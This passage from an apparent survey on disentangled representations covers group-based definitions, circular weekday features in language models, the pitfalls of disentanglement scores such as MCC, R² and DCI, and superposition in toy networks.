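Some splits also mix position and colour. For example, we can replace the plain colour change with a move that changes the colour by one step and also takes the object one column to the right. Together with the plain sideways moves, this generates the same group as before, and the group is still a direct product. A code that stores the hue and the difference between column and hue is disentangled with respect to this split, even though it is an unnatural way to describe the object. Higgins and colleagues acknowledged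 that such splits exist, but argued that the structure of the world makes some splits natural and that an agent could discover these by acting. Gravity, for example, distinguishes vertical from horizontal movement. They left the search for natural splits to future work, so their definition can only test a representation against a split that someone has already chosen.

Under this definition, rotations about the three axes of space cannot be separate factors. Turning a book by 90 degrees about one axis and then about another leaves it in a different orientation from making the same turns in the opposite order, whereas in a direct product the order of moves from different factors never matters. Orientation as a whole therefore gets one part of the vector, which can still be separate from colour. This is counterintuitive, but it is a strength of the definition, because it shows that no learning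 method should be expected to separate the three axes.

Many changes do not belong to a group. Caselles-Dupré and colleagues mention eating an item, which an agent may be unable to undo, and obstacles, which break the symmetry of the grid wherever they block a move.

### Learning from actions

Caselles-Dupré and colleagues also argued that the symmetries cannot be learned from still images alone. In a world with three hues, a colour step could lead from red to green to blue and back to red, or from red to blue to green and back to red. Both versions produce the same set of images, so no learner can tell from the images which change of the vector corresponds to a step. A learner needs transitions, each made up of an image, an action and the image that follows.

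They trained a VAE on such transitions in a grid world where the object could only change position. Each of the four actions had its own matrix, and the network had to predict the next code by multiplying the current code by that matrix. The learned matrices came very close to the ideal rotations. An ordinary VAE with the same four coordinates had used only two of them. But the researchers had restricted each matrix to act on one pair of coordinates. When they lifted this restriction, the actions were still linear, but the code mixed horizontal and vertical position. The separation therefore came from the design, although the network did learn from the transitions how the moves act.

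In *Disentanglement by means of action-induced representations*, Muñoz-Gil, Poulsen Nautrup and colleagues (2026) instead treated actions as experiments that reveal some of an object's hidden properties without changing them. For example, gravity exerts a force that depends on the object's mass, and an electric field exerts one that depends on its charge. The code must predict the result of each experiment from as few coordinates as possible. They proved, under some technical conditions, that such a code separates whatever several experiments have in common from the rest. If the gravity and electric experiments can be run both separately and together, the code must separate mass from charge. If the electric experiment can't be run alone, a code that stores the mass and the sum of mass and charge does equally well, so only the mass is sure to get its own coordinate.

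In a simulation, they observed the paths of particles after a collision and in an electric field. Their network stored the mass in one coordinate and the ratio of charge to mass in the other. This is correct under their theory, because the path in an electric field depends only on that ratio. The factors depend on the available experiments, much as they depend on the chosen split in Higgins and colleagues' definition.

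### Days of the week in language models

The days of the week are like a grid world with a single row of seven cells, where "one day later" is a step to the right. A linear disentangled code for them needs a plane. Engels, Michaud and colleagues found such planes in language models (*Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, 2025).

They first had to define when a plane counts as one feature rather than two separate directions. They call a feature reducible if some rotation and shift splits it into parts that are statistically independent, as might happen with latitude and longitude, or that never occur together, as with breeds of dog. Otherwise it is irreducible. Real data rarely meet these conditions exactly, so they used two scores that measure how nearly a feature meets them.

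They looked for candidates with sparse autoencoders. They expected an autoencoder to cover a circle with several directions at small angles to one another, so they grouped the learned directions by similarity. They then rebuilt the activation vectors from one group at a time and plotted the results. In GPT-2, a small model from 2019, they found groups in which the weekdays, the months and the years of the twentieth century lay in order around a circle. Out of 1,000 groups, these three ranked 9th, 15th and 28th on a combination of the two scores. Mistral 7B also had circles for weekdays and months. The researchers found few other multi-dimensional features they could interpret, and they could not say whether such features are rare or the method misses them.

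A model might not use a circle that appears in a plot, so Engels and colleagues gave three models prompts such as "Two days from Monday is" and "Four months from January is".

| Model | Weekday questions right (of 49) | Month questions right (of 144) |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 29 | 143 |
| Mistral 7B | 31 | 125 |
| GPT-2 | 8 | 10 |

Guessing would give about 7 and 12 correct answers, so GPT-2 has the circles but can't do the task. For the other two models, the researchers edited the activation vector at the word for the starting day or month. They trained a linear map from the vector's five main directions of variation to a point on a circle, then moved this point to the angle of another day, say from Monday to Friday. They replaced everything else in the vector with its average over all the questions to remove any other trace of Monday.

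In the early layers, the edit shifted the answer almost as much as replacing the whole vector with one from a real question about Friday. The researchers measured the shift as the logit of the old answer minus that of the new one, where a logit is the raw score a model gives to a possible next word. At layer 8 of Mistral, editing the circle gave a difference of −2.58 on the weekday questions. Editing the plane from the sparse autoencoder, which was found without these questions, gave −2.01. The day's position on the circle thus has a causal effect on the answer.

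### Why a circle, and what the model does with it

In *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026) traced the circles to a symmetry of text. How often two months appear near each other depends mostly on how far apart they are in the year, so moving both forward by the same number of months hardly changes the statistics. They proved that a simple model that learns word vectors from such co-occurrences will then place the months along sine and cosine waves, and one sine-cosine pair makes a circle. The vectors inside large language models matched the predicted shapes. In *Group-Invariant Statistics Determine Embedding Geometry*, Storan, Tolias and Miolane (2026) extended the proof to other symmetry groups and tested it on data including the chords in Bach's chorales. Text can therefore reveal a symmetry without any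 actions, because neighbouring months tend to appear together, whereas a set of separate images has no record of which hue follows which.

Engels and colleagues called the circles the fundamental unit of computation for their questions. Later work supports the narrower claim that, in Llama-3.1-8B, the circle stores the day and a different mechanism does the arithmetic. In *Arithmetic in the Wild*, Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) studied how this model answers "what month is six months after August?" If the model rotated the circle by six months, the circle should be present where the model combines the two inputs. The researchers found that the model adds 6 and 8 as ordinary numbers at layer 18, gets 14, and converts this to February in later layers. When they copied the relevant part of the activation vector into a plain addition question, the model answered with the sum, or with the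 sum plus 100, in over 60% of cases, and never with a month. The circle for the answer became reliably detectable only at layers 22 to 25. This is compatible with the edits by Engels and colleagues, which changed the input day before any addition. The symmetry-based definition requires only that a suitable rotation exist, so the representation can meet it even though the network never performs the rotation.

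It is also unclear whether the points between two days mean anything. Engels and colleagues found that the activation for "very late on Monday" lies slightly towards Tuesday, and took this as a sign that the model represents time continuously. In *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*, Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues (2026) moved the activation vector along a curve through the seven days, and the model's answers passed through the days in order. When they moved it in a straight line between two days, the answers jumped between days that are not neighbours.

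However, they did this close to the output. In *Spokes, not a Ring*, Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026) repeated the experiment at layer 2 and found that the output changed little when the vector was near a day and abruptly between days. Times of day shifted the vector by at most 6.3 degrees around the ring, and phrases like "very rainy" shifted it by a similar amount, while neighbouring days are 44 to 60 degrees apart. Moving the vector halfway to the next day changed the model's predicted hour by less than 0.02 hours, while an equally large push in a direction outside the ring's plane changed it by one to two hours. The model thus keeps the time of day almost entirely separate from the day of the week, and the ring is better described as seven separate positions. Gupta and colleagues point out that weekdays are discrete, so a concept that varies continuously, such as colour, might behave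 differently.

### One concept, one direction

Many researchers assume that each concept in a language model has a single direction. The days of the week are a counterexample if the concept is "day of the week", which takes up a plane, but not if the concept is "Monday". If the seven days are evenly spaced on a circle of radius 1, Monday's point has a projection of 1 onto its own direction, while the nearest other days have projections of only 0.62. A linear probe along that direction with a threshold of 0.8 would identify Monday perfectly, and six similar probes would identify the other days. The success of all seven probes would not show that their directions lie in one plane.

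In Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024), Chris Olah responded to the circles by separating two claims that his team had previously conflated. The first is that features are one-dimensional. The second is that they behave linearly, meaning that the network combines features by adding their vectors and strengthens a feature by scaling up its vector. A circle contradicts only the claim about dimension, and Olah considers linear behaviour more important because most interpretability methods depend on it. He suggested that a circle is more naturally one multi-dimensional feature if the points between the days have a meaning, for example if "midnight on Tuesday" lies between Tuesday and Wednesday. By that test, the results of Gupta and colleagues favour seven directions that happen to share a plane.

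## Measuring disentanglement: the example of an electrical circuit

Definitions of disentanglement describe a perfect code, which trained networks at best approximate. Researchers therefore use scores, usually between 0 and 1, that compare a network's code with factors they already know. The common scores measure different properties, so one code can do very well on one score and very badly on another. In a paper at an August 2026 conference on uncertainty in artificial intelligence, Joshi and colleagues worked out when each score is misleading. Their running example is an electrical circuit, where even the number of factors is unclear.

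### Four quantities and two degrees of freedom

A current flows through a resistor while instruments record the state of the circuit. Four quantities explain the readings: the ambient temperature T, the resistance R, the current I and the voltage V. Two physical laws connect them:

R = R₀·(1 + α·(T − T₀))

V = I·R

R₀ is the resistance at a reference temperature T₀, and α describes how strongly the material's resistance changes with temperature. For example, if R₀ is 10 ohms at 20 degrees and α is 0.004, the resistance at 45 degrees is 11 ohms, and a current of 2 amperes gives 22 volts. An engineer can measure T, I, R and V separately but can freely choose only two of them, because T and I together determine R and V.

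A network that learned from the instrument readings might store all four quantities, or only T and I, which contain the same information. Joshi and colleagues regard both as correct descriptions at different levels of detail, and argue that the choice between them depends on what the representation is for. But a disentanglement score compares the representation with one list of factors, which someone has to choose beforehand.

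### Correlations and linear readouts

The mean correlation coefficient (MCC) tests for coordinate disentanglement. To calculate it, one correlates every coordinate with every factor, pairs each factor with a different coordinate so that the sum of the absolute correlations is as high as possible, and averages the absolute correlations of the pairs. An appendix to *ICE-BeeM* (2020), which proposed a method for learning identifiable representations, describes this calculation and gives the usual interpretation: "A high MCC means that we recovered the true latents" (the factors). MCC is also the most popular score. Joshi and colleagues reviewed 62 papers on nonlinear ICA and related methods, of which 25 used MCC, nine used R² and two used DCI.

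The ordinary (Pearson) correlation measures how well a straight line relates two quantities. If a factor has a standard Gaussian distribution, its correlation with its cube is only 3/√15, or about 0.77, although each determines the other. A variant of MCC that uses rank (Spearman) correlation gives 1 here and for any other transformation that preserves the order of the values.

R² is the share of a factor's variance that a predictor explains. Researchers usually fit a weighted sum of all the coordinates to each factor, calculate R² on held-out examples, and average over the factors. This is in effect a linear probe for factors that take a range of values. The rotated code for sentiment and tense would get a perfect score, so R² can't show whether the factors line up with the coordinates, and it comes closer to testing subspace disentanglement.

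### Disentanglement, completeness and informativeness

Eastwood and Williams (2018), in *A Framework for the Quantitative Evaluation of Disentangled Representations*, also trained predictors of the factors, but then examined which coordinates each predictor used. One predictor was the lasso, a linear regression with a penalty that pushes unneeded weights to zero. A coordinate's importance is the size of its weight. The other was a random forest, which averages many decision trees, and a coordinate's importance is the share of the trees' splits that use it. The framework has three scores, known together as DCI.

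The disentanglement score measures whether a coordinate serves one factor or several. One takes the coordinate's importance for each factor and rescales these numbers to add up to 1, giving shares p₁, …, p_K for K factors. The score is 1 minus their entropy:

D = 1 + Σ p_k · log_K p_k

The base of the logarithm is the number of factors, which makes the lowest possible score 0. With two factors:

- Shares of (1, 0) have zero entropy, so D = 1.
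- Shares of (0.9, 0.1) have an entropy of 0.137 + 0.332 = 0.469, so D is about 0.53.
- Shares of (0.5, 0.5) have an entropy of 1, so D = 0.

A small amount of mixing thus lowers the score by almost half. The meaning of a score also depends on the number of factors. On dSprites, which has five factors, β-VAEs scored 0.19 on average, which is what a coordinate would get if it were about equally important for three or four of them. The overall score is an average weighted by each coordinate's total importance, so unused coordinates do not lower it.

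Completeness applies the same formula to each factor's importances across the coordinates, with the number of coordinates as the base of the logarithm. It is low when a factor is spread over several coordinates, whereas disentanglement is low when a coordinate mixes several factors. Suppose a code for the circuit has four coordinates, two of which are copies of T and two of which are copies of I, and the predictor uses both copies of each factor equally. Each coordinate encodes only one factor, so disentanglement is 1. T has shares of (0.5, 0.5, 0, 0), so its completeness is 1 − log₄2 = 0.5.

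For the opposite case, suppose T and I are whole numbers from 0 to 9, one coordinate stores 10·T + I, and a second coordinate is always zero. A temperature of 3 and a current of 7 give 37, and a large enough random forest can recover both digits from that number. Completeness is 1 because each factor is stored in a single coordinate, but disentanglement is 0 because that coordinate is equally important for predicting both factors.

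A code can have low completeness without being flawed, for example when a factor wraps around. If a code with ten coordinates stores an angle as a cosine and a sine of equal importance, the angle's completeness is 1 − log₁₀2, or about 0.70.

Informativeness is based on prediction error and measures whether the code contains the factors at all. All three scores depend on the choice of predictor. Eastwood and Williams tested a VAE on images of a teapot that varied in orientation and colour, and its disentanglement score was 0.67 with the lasso and 0.86 with the random forest. DCI scores from two papers are therefore comparable only if both used the same kind of predictor.

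### How hard the factors are to extract

In *DCI-ES*, Eastwood, Nicolicioiu and colleagues (2022) added explicitness, a measure of how simple a predictor can be and still recover the factors. Almudévar and Ortega use the same word for the mere presence of the information. Eastwood and colleagues train a series of predictors of increasing capacity, such as neural networks with increasingly wide layers, and plot the error against the capacity. Explicitness is 1 if the simplest predictor already reaches the lowest error, and 0 if the error falls in a straight line from the error of guessing to zero. The product code for sentiment and tense would have perfect informativeness but lower explicitness, because a small neural network can recover the tense but a linear predictor can't. The framework's fifth score is size, the number of factors divided by the number of coordinates.

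If the code has as many coordinates as there are factors and the simplest predictor is linear, perfect scores correspond to particular kinds of identifiability. If informativeness and explicitness are both 1, the code recovers the factors up to an invertible linear transformation. If disentanglement, completeness and informativeness are all 1, it recovers each factor in its own coordinate, possibly stretched. If all four scores are 1, the code can differ from the factors only in order and sign.

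Eastwood and colleagues tested the scores on photographs of a robot arm with seven known factors. A linear mixture of the true factors scored only 0.13 for disentanglement but 1.0 for explicitness. A β-VAE was much better disentangled than a plain VAE (0.46 against 0.15) but hardly more explicit (0.74 against 0.71). Across 30 representations, explicitness correlated at 0.96 with the performance of linear predictors on 14 later tasks, and disentanglement correlated far less. But each task was to predict either a weighted sum of the factors or whether one factor exceeded its median, so a code from which a linear predictor can recover the factors was bound to do well.

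### One set of codes, three verdicts

The following table applies the definitions to codes for two independent standard Gaussian factors, z₁ and z₂, assuming unlimited data and a linear predictor without a regularization penalty.

| Code | MCC (Pearson) | Disentanglement | R² |
|---|---|---|---|
| (3z₂, −z₁) | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| (z₁³, z₂³) | 0.77 | 1 | 0.60 |
| (z₁ + z₂, z₁ − z₂) | 0.71 | 0 | 1 |
| (z₁ + 0.5z₂, z₂ + 0.5z₁) | 0.89 | 0.08 | 1 |
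| (z₁) | 1 | 1 | 0.50 |

The fourth code is heavily mixed, although its MCC of 0.89 looks close to success. Its disentanglement is 0.08 because recovering z₁ takes twice as much weight on the first coordinate as on the second, giving shares of two thirds and one third. Only R² shows that the last code has lost z₂ entirely.

Joshi and colleagues studied such disagreements systematically. They drew factors at random, usually five factors with 1,000 samples, and calculated the codes from them by formula instead of training networks. Since they knew exactly how each code related to the factors, they could attribute any wrong result to the score. Codes that real networks learn may have several of these problems at once.

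### Correlated factors

A thermostat in the circuit's room could make temperature and current rise and fall together. Let z₁ and z₂ now have a correlation of ρ, and take the fourth code from the table. The covariance of z₁ with the first coordinate is 1 + 0.5ρ, and the coordinate's variance is 1.25 + ρ. Their correlation is therefore

(1 + 0.5ρ) / √(1.25 + ρ)

This is 0.89 for ρ = 0 and 0.99 for ρ = 0.9. By symmetry, z₂ has the same correlation with the second coordinate, so these values are also the MCC. The mixing is the same in both cases, but at ρ = 0.9 z₂ is so similar to z₁ that adding half of it makes little difference. Joshi and colleagues proved that the MCC of such a mixture approaches 1 as the correlation approaches 1 or −1, and in their experiments mixed codes reached an MCC of 0.97.

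In the same example, the disentanglement score stays at 0.08 whatever the correlation, because the weights that undo the mixing stay the same. But the score falls close to zero with even moderate mixing, so in the experiments a mixed code that retained everything scored almost the same as a useless one.

A perfect code can also get too low a disentanglement score if one factor determines another. In the circuit, if a code stores T and R in separate coordinates, a random forest can predict either quantity from either coordinate. If these were the only two factors and the forest used both coordinates equally, the code would get a disentanglement score of 0.

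Correlation between factors doesn't distort R² if the predictor sees the whole code, but it can if the predictor sees only one part. Yao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *The Third Pillar of Causal Analysis?*, trained a model to represent one of three causally related factors. Its output predicted that factor with an R² of 0.998, but also predicted the other two with 0.75 and 0.80, although it was not supposed to contain them. They conclude that R² measures predictability, not identifiability. They also warned about MCC before Joshi and colleagues did, but overstated the problem. They said that any linear mixture of two related factors has an MCC of 1, but the formula gives that value only in the limit.

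Yao and colleagues proposed an alternative, T-MEX, which tests whether a coordinate still depends on a factor once all the other factors are known, and counts the mismatches with the expected pattern. The well-trained model averaged 0.12 mismatches, and a deliberately corrupted version had 2. T-MEX handles correlation better than MCC does, but Joshi and colleagues found that it fails when the code drops factors or has more coordinates than factors.

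### Dropped factors

MCC averages only over matched pairs. Two codes for the circuit, (T, I) and (T, R), therefore both score 1, although the first fully describes the circuit and the second leaves out the current. In an experiment with ten independent factors, a code that kept only one of them still had an MCC of 1.

R² falls in proportion to the number of lost factors, which is right if they are independent. It also stays near 1 if the missing factor is a function of a single remaining one, as R is of T. But voltage depends on both current and temperature through a product, which a weighted sum can only approximate. In the experiments, even a nonlinear predictor failed to capture a dependence on two factors, so the scores fell as if the code had lost information, although it had lost none. A more flexible predictor might learn the product, so this failure probably comes from the predictor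 rather than the idea behind R².

Joshi and colleagues give conflicting results for a code that drops some factors but keeps the rest separate. They prove that its disentanglement approaches 1, but one of their plots shows it declining steadily. This is probably because the proof sets a lost factor's importances to zero, while the usual procedure rescales every factor's importances to add up to 1, so noise from trying to predict a lost factor looks like mixing.

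### More coordinates than factors

Most representations in large networks have more coordinates than labelled factors. Joshi and colleagues stored each factor in a separate group of coordinates, for example as its sine and cosine. This code kept all the information about the factors and didn't mix them. Its disentanglement score stayed near 1, but its MCC was about 0.85 with two coordinates per factor and about 0.65 with ten, because MCC matches each factor to only one coordinate.

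For linear mixtures, disentanglement was the misleading score. It rose from about 0.42 to 0.80 as the number of coordinates grew from 1.5 to ten times the number of factors, although every coordinate still mixed the factors. The robot-arm photographs are a more extreme case. Using random forests as predictors, Eastwood and colleagues measured a disentanglement of 0.84 for the raw pixels and 0.39 for the β-VAE. A forest can probably pick a different handful of the thousands of pixels for each factor, so few pixels are used for more than one. When the predictors were small neural networks, the pixels scored only 0.22.

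### Random codes

A code of random numbers should score zero, but MCC searches for the best match, and a long enough search finds one by chance. If two quantities are unrelated, their correlation over n samples is typically about 1/√n in size. The largest of m such correlations is about √(2 ln m) times that, so the chance level of MCC is roughly

√(2 ln m / n)

for m coordinates and n samples. With ten coordinates, this gives 0.21 for 100 samples and 0.48 for 20. The true level can be higher in small samples. Joshi and colleagues measured an MCC of about 0.83 for random numbers when there were half as many coordinates as samples. Disentanglement rose moderately, and R² stayed close to zero because they calculated it on data the predictor had not seen.

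They advise against trusting MCC when the number of coordinates exceeds a tenth of the number of samples, and give a Llama model with 4,096 coordinates and a few hundred samples as a typical violation. Their own formula doesn't support using this ratio for large models. With 4,096 coordinates and 500 samples, the ratio is about 8, but the chance level is only 0.18, because it depends on the logarithm of the number of coordinates and much more strongly on the number of samples.

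Directly measuring the chance level avoids the question. Joshi and colleagues recommend reporting the score of a random code of the same size next to the real code's score. Klotz, Dantas and colleagues (2026) did something similar for image models in *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations*. They matched the features of sparse autoencoders to human labels and found that larger dictionaries scored higher simply because they contained more candidate features, so they subtracted the score of an untrained autoencoder.

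### Choosing a score

MCC, disentanglement and completeness are suitable for testing whether each factor has its own coordinate if the factors are independent, there are as many coordinates as factors, and samples are plentiful. For correlated factors, Joshi and colleagues recommend R², but R² can't show whether each factor has its own coordinate, since it is equally high for aligned and mixed codes. Disentanglement computed from a linear predictor is a better choice for correlated factors if it is used as a pass-or-fail test and there is enough data to estimate the weights.

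R² shows whether a later layer could read every factor with a weighted sum, and explicitness shows how much more than a weighted sum it would need. If the code is much longer than the list of factors, it is worth reporting disentanglement and completeness as separate scores, along with R² and the scores of a random code.

None of these scores measures interventional disentanglement, because they are all computed from recorded pairs of codes and factors, without changing a code to see what happens. Mueller and colleagues found that language model features with high disentanglement scores often affected several concepts when used for steering.

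## Superposition in a toy network: five features in two dimensions

Most of the codes discussed so far had enough coordinates to give each factor its own. The β-VAEs, for example, had ten coordinates for the five factors of dSprites. Language involves far more factors. As Elhage and colleagues note in their 2022 toy-model paper, language models store information even about people whose names probably make up fewer than one in a million tokens, and a layer with a few thousand dimensions can't have a separate coordinate for each of them. They studied what happens when a network has fewer dimensions than features, using networks small enough to draw.

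### The network and its task

The input is a list of *m* feature values, x₁ to x_m. The researchers generate these at random and treat them as the activations of an imagined larger network with one neuron per feature. They therefore know the true features, which nobody knows for a language model.

Each feature is 0 with probability *S*, its sparsity, and otherwise takes a random value between 0 and 1. This imitates language, where most tokens have nothing to do with any particular person or topic. Each feature also has an importance Iᵢ, which is the weight given to errors in that feature.

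The network compresses the list into a vector *h* with only *d* entries, where *d* is smaller than *m*, and then tries to rebuild the list:

h = Wx

x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b)

*W* is a matrix with one column per feature. Column Wᵢ is the direction of feature *i*, so *h* is the sum of the directions of the active features, each multiplied by the feature's value. Output *i* is the product of *h* with the same direction Wᵢ, plus a constant bᵢ called the bias. ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Training minimises the squared error, weighted by importance:

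L = Σₓ Σᵢ Iᵢ (xᵢ − x′ᵢ)²

Rotating all the columns of *W* together does not change the output, so the coordinates of *h*, like those of the residual stream, have no special status.

### What sparsity changes

Without the ReLU, the network does best by storing the *d* most important features in perpendicular directions and dropping the rest. Up to some simplification, its loss is

Σᵢ Iᵢ (1 − ‖Wᵢ‖²)² + Σ_{i≠j} Iⱼ (Wᵢ·Wⱼ)²

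The first sum falls when the network represents more features. The second measures interference, the false signal that one feature causes in another's readout because their directions overlap. In the linear network, representing an extra feature never reduces the first sum by more than it increases the second.

The ReLU changes the second sum. If feature *i* is the only active one and has the value 1, the false signal in output *j* becomes ReLU(Wᵢ·Wⱼ + bⱼ). A negative overlap then causes no error, and a negative bias can cancel a small positive overlap. Interference still causes errors when several features are active together, but this happens less often when features are sparser.

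Elhage and colleagues trained such a network on five features of different importance with a two-dimensional *h*:

- With no sparsity, the two most important features got perpendicular directions and the network dropped the other three.
- At 80% sparsity, the four most important features formed two antipodal pairs. The two features of a pair point in opposite directions along one line. The network dropped the fifth.
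- At 90% sparsity, the network represented all five features, with directions that point to the corners of a pentagon.

Two equally important features in one dimension show why an antipodal pair can work better than storing a single feature. Let *p* be the probability that a feature is active. If the network stores only one feature, the best constant output for the other is its average value, p/2, and the expected squared error is p/3 − p²/4. If it stores them as +1 and −1, then h = x₁ − x₂, and both outputs are exactly right whenever at most one feature is active. When both are active, each output is too low by the smaller of the two values. Averaged over all inputs, the total squared error is p²/3. Storing both is better when *p* is below 4/7, or about 57%, and at p = 0.05 it makes the error about 19 times smaller.

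The two error curves cross at that point, so the best arrangement changes abruptly as sparsity rises. Elhage and colleagues found the same sudden changes in trained networks and called them phase changes. Researchers at Redwood Research, DeepMind and OpenAI reproduced the basic results. The Redwood group also found that the boundaries between arrangements differ considerably with other activation functions, so the exact thresholds are a poor guide to other networks.

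### The pentagon with one active feature

Suppose the five directions have length 1 and are spaced 72 degrees apart, and only feature 1 is active, with the value 1. The vector *h* then equals W₁, and each feature's readout is the cosine of the angle between its direction and W₁.

| Feature | Angle from feature 1 | Readout | After ReLU | Output with bias −0.45 and directions of length 1.20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
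| 1 | 0° | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 72° | 0.31 | 0.31 | 0 |
| 3 | 144° | −0.81 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 216° | −0.81 | 0 | 0 |
| 5 | 288° | 0.31 | 0.31 | 0 |

The ReLU removes the two large false signals, which are negative, and leaves the two small positive ones. A bias of −0.31 would cancel those, but it would also reduce the true signal to 0.69. Lengthening the directions to about 1.20 multiplies every readout by 1.45, and a bias of −0.45 then leaves 1 for the active feature and 0 for all the others.

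This correction is exact only for a feature with the value 1. A feature at 0.5 comes out as 0.28, and one below 0.31 comes out as 0. The correction halves the total squared error for a single active feature, from 0.064 to 0.032, averaged over all values between 0 and 1. The pentagons Elhage and colleagues obtained by training also have a slight negative bias and lengthened directions.

They measured how much room a feature gets by its dimensionality,

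Dᵢ = ‖Wᵢ‖² / Σⱼ (Ŵᵢ·Wⱼ)²

where Ŵᵢ is Wᵢ rescaled to length 1. For the pentagon, the denominator is 1 + 2·(0.31)² + 2·(0.81)², or 2.5, so each feature has 2/5 of a dimension. Each member of an antipodal pair has 1/2. In networks with many equally important features, the features clustered at such fractions, including 2/3 for triangles and 3/4 for tetrahedra. The researchers thought that this tidy geometry was probably at least partly peculiar to the toy model.

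### Two active features

If two neighbouring features, say 1 and 2, are both active with the value 1, their uncorrected readouts are 1.31 each, and the other three are negative. The network identifies the right features but overestimates their values.

If features 1 and 3 are active instead, the result is much worse. Their readouts are only 0.19 each, while feature 2, which is absent, has the highest readout at 0.62. With the bias and lengthened directions from the table, the output is 0.45 for feature 2 and zero for all the others. This happens because W₁ + W₃ equals 0.62·W₂, so the vector is the same one that feature 2 would produce alone with the value 0.62.

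Half of the ten possible pairs collide in this way, so the pentagon is useful only if features rarely occur together. Two or more of the five features are active in 26% of inputs at 80% sparsity, and in 8% at 90% sparsity.

The damage from an overlap thus depends on how the features are used. *Interference Beyond Geometry in Concept Extraction* (Costa and Tolooshams, 2026) proposes a measure that takes this into account. It multiplies the overlap of two directions by how often both features are active and by the average product of their values at those times. For features 1 and 3 at 90% sparsity, this gives −0.81 × 0.01 × 0.25, or about −0.002. Their large overlap rarely matters because they are active together only 1% of the time.

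Unlike the features in this example, real features are not independent. When Elhage and colleagues trained networks on features that tended to occur together, the networks gave those features perpendicular directions if there was room and neighbouring directions otherwise. Features that never occurred together often took opposite directions. When features were less sparse, the networks merged correlated pairs, storing only the sum of the two features along a single direction. Merged features are not disentangled in any sense, because *h* no longer contains the information needed to tell them apart.

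### What superposition does to disentanglement

Elhage and colleagues treat disentanglement and superposition as related but different problems. They describe much disentanglement research as trying to give meaning to axes that have none by default. But many neurons already respond to a single thing, so the question is why others don't. Superposition is one possible explanation.

They also suggest that superposition may be a major reason disentanglement is difficult. Methods such as the β-VAE assume that a few important factors explain the data, but many rare features that are each minor might matter a great deal together. A VAE's Gaussian prior may even encourage superposition, since a sum of sparse, independent features looks more Gaussian as more features are added.

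Superposition rules out coordinate disentanglement for the full set of features, because *m* features need *m* coordinates and the layer has only *d*. No change of basis fixes this. A rotation can align the rotated code for sentiment and tense with the coordinates, but in the pentagon any two neighbouring directions span the plane, so each of the other three is a weighted sum of them. For example, W₁ + W₃ = 0.62·W₂ remains true after any linear change of coordinates. Elhage and colleagues use this linear dependence as their test, counting a linear representation as in superposition if the matrix WᵀW has no inverse.

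Exact subspace disentanglement fails for the same reason, since a plane has room for at most two separate parts.

An approximate form of subspace disentanglement survives while few features are active. If the directions have length 1 and there is no bias, the readout of feature *i* is

xᵢ + Σ_{j≠i} xⱼ (Wᵢ·Wⱼ)

Only active features contribute to the sum. In two dimensions the overlaps are large, so two active features are enough to cause a collision. Overlaps are usually smaller in higher dimensions. Two random directions in *d* dimensions typically overlap by about 1/√d, which is 0.016 for 4,096 dimensions. If 20 other features are active with the value 1 and their overlaps have random signs, the false signals partly cancel and typically add up to about 0.07. With 1,000 active features they reach about 0.5, and the readout becomes unreliable.

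Two particular concepts can be separate even in a layer with superposition. Sentiment and tense, for example, could have exactly perpendicular directions in a layer where thousands of other features overlap. In larger toy networks, Elhage and colleagues found that features from one correlated group had nearly perpendicular directions, even though the network as a whole was in superposition.

Interventional disentanglement is also approximate at best. Adding W₁ to *h* changes the readout of every feature whose direction overlaps with W₁. In a large space each change is small and a later layer may filter it out, but many small changes can add up. Elhage and colleagues made small changes to the input that exploited these overlaps, and found that the toy networks' vulnerability to them more than tripled as superposition formed. The vulnerability closely tracked the number of features per dimension.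 They hesitated to conclude that superposition explains why real networks are similarly vulnerable.

Interpretability researchers also use "disentangle" to mean recovering separate features from a superposed layer. *Superposition disentanglement of neural representations reveals hidden alignment* (2025) uses the word this way and shows that two networks with identical features can look dissimilar when compared, because they superpose those features differently.

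In *From superposition to sparse codes*, Klindt, O'Neill and colleagues (2025) connect this sense of the word to identifiability. They argue that a network trained to classify its inputs recovers the true features up to a linear transformation, and that sparsity can then allow each feature to be recovered separately, up to reordering. In one illustration, they added an image network's activation vector for a picture of an elephant to its vector for a picture of a pink ball, and the sum closely resembled the vector for a picture of both. If their assumptions hold, a superposed layer compresses a longer code that has coordinate disentanglement, and a method such as a sparse autoencoder might recover that code.

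### How many features fit

In *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026) asked how many dimensions a layer needs for *m* features if at most *k* are active at once. They separate two claims that researchers often treat as one. Linear representation means the activation vector is a weighted sum of feature directions, as in h = Wx. Linear accessibility means a weighted sum of the entries of *h* recovers each feature's value to within a tolerance ε.

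Suppose the five features are represented by unit vectors pointing to the corners of a regular pentagon, each feature is either 0 or 1, and at most two are active at once. The sixteen possible inputs then give sixteen different vectors. A vector has length 1 for a single feature, 1.62 for a neighbouring pair, 0.62 for any other pair, and 0 when no feature is active. Vectors of the same length point in different directions. A nonlinear decoder can therefore always recover the features.

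A linear probe can't separate the inputs that contain feature 2 from those that don't. The pairs {2, 4} and {2, 5} contain feature 2, and the average of their vectors is 0.19·W₂. This lies between the vectors for two inputs without feature 2, which are 0 for the empty input and 0.62·W₂ for the pair {1, 3}. If the probe's weighted sum were above its threshold for both {2, 4} and {2, 5}, it would also be above the threshold for their average, and so for at least one of the inputs without feature 2.

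The difference grows with the number of active features:

| Way of reading the features | Dimensions needed for *m* features with *k* active |
|---|---|
| Any decoder | about k · log(m/k) are enough |
| Weighted sums only | about k² · log m are enough |
| Weighted sums only | at least about (k²/log k) · log(m/k) are necessary |

The first row is a classical result from compressed sensing, the theory of recovering sparse signals from few measurements. Its decoder searches the lists of feature values that would produce the observed vector for the one with the smallest sum of absolute values. A single network layer can't carry out this search. The other two rows are results from Garg and colleagues and leave out constants that depend on ε.

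Their proof that k² · log m dimensions are enough uses random directions. If no two directions overlap by more than ε/k, then k active features can cause a total false signal of at most ε. With enough dimensions, random directions satisfy this condition. For a million features with five active at once, and a tolerance of 0.5, the limit for telling a feature at 1 from one at 0, the construction needs about 5,500 dimensions. Raising the number of features to a trillion only doubles this, to about 11,000. Keeping a million features but raising the number active from five to ten quadruples it, to about 22,000. These figures cover the worst case, in which all the false signals add up, and typical errors are much smaller.

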